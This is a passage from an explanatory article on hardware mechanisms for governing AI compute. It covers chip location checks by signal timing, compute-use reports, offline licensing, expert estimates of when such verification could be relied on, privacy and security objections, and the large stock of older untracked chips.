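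Location verification would let a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, as in attestation, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

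Location checks are the closest to ready of the mechanisms for tracking chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was preparing optional software to help operators monitor their chips, and that year members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips. But these checks don't reveal remote use. As the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, a developer can get around them by renting chips in another country, which Chinese companies did in Malaysia.

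O'Gara and colleagues describe more ambitious mechanisms. A chip could produce a tamper-resistant report of how much computation a job used without revealing the model or data. Encrypted links could confirm or limit how many chips work together. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working without a valid digital licence. The EU, California and New York laws require none of these mechanisms.

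A limit on linked chips would also need regular updating. Under a limit of 1,000 chips, a developer could do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days with H100s, well below the EU's threshold, but more than 5 × 10²⁵ with Rubins training in 8 bits.

Experts disagree widely about when governments could rely on such mechanisms to check one another. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief range from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never. The difficulty is that a government could open the chip and attack it directly, as the TEE.fail researchers did on a small budget. The board suggests intermediate steps, such as tamper-detecting power meters and data centres that rival governments build and guard together. Power meters don't require new chips, but they can't show what a chip is computing.

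Privacy and security objections apply even if the technology works. Reports on chip use could expose trade secrets or help a government monitor its citizens, and Sastry and colleagues warn that control over computing could concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, which would spare most universities and start-ups. Remote licences could also be used to disable chips, so a hacker or hostile government that obtained the licensing keys could shut down a country's AI services. Fear of this may push buyers towards other suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

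Older chips limit all of these plans. O'Gara and colleagues think software updates could add some functions to existing hardware, but an owner who wants to avoid tracking can refuse to install them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, so a mechanism introduced with 2028 chips would leave a very large stock untracked. That stock would matter less as newer chips outpaced it, but 32,000 old H100s at 40% utilisation would still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.
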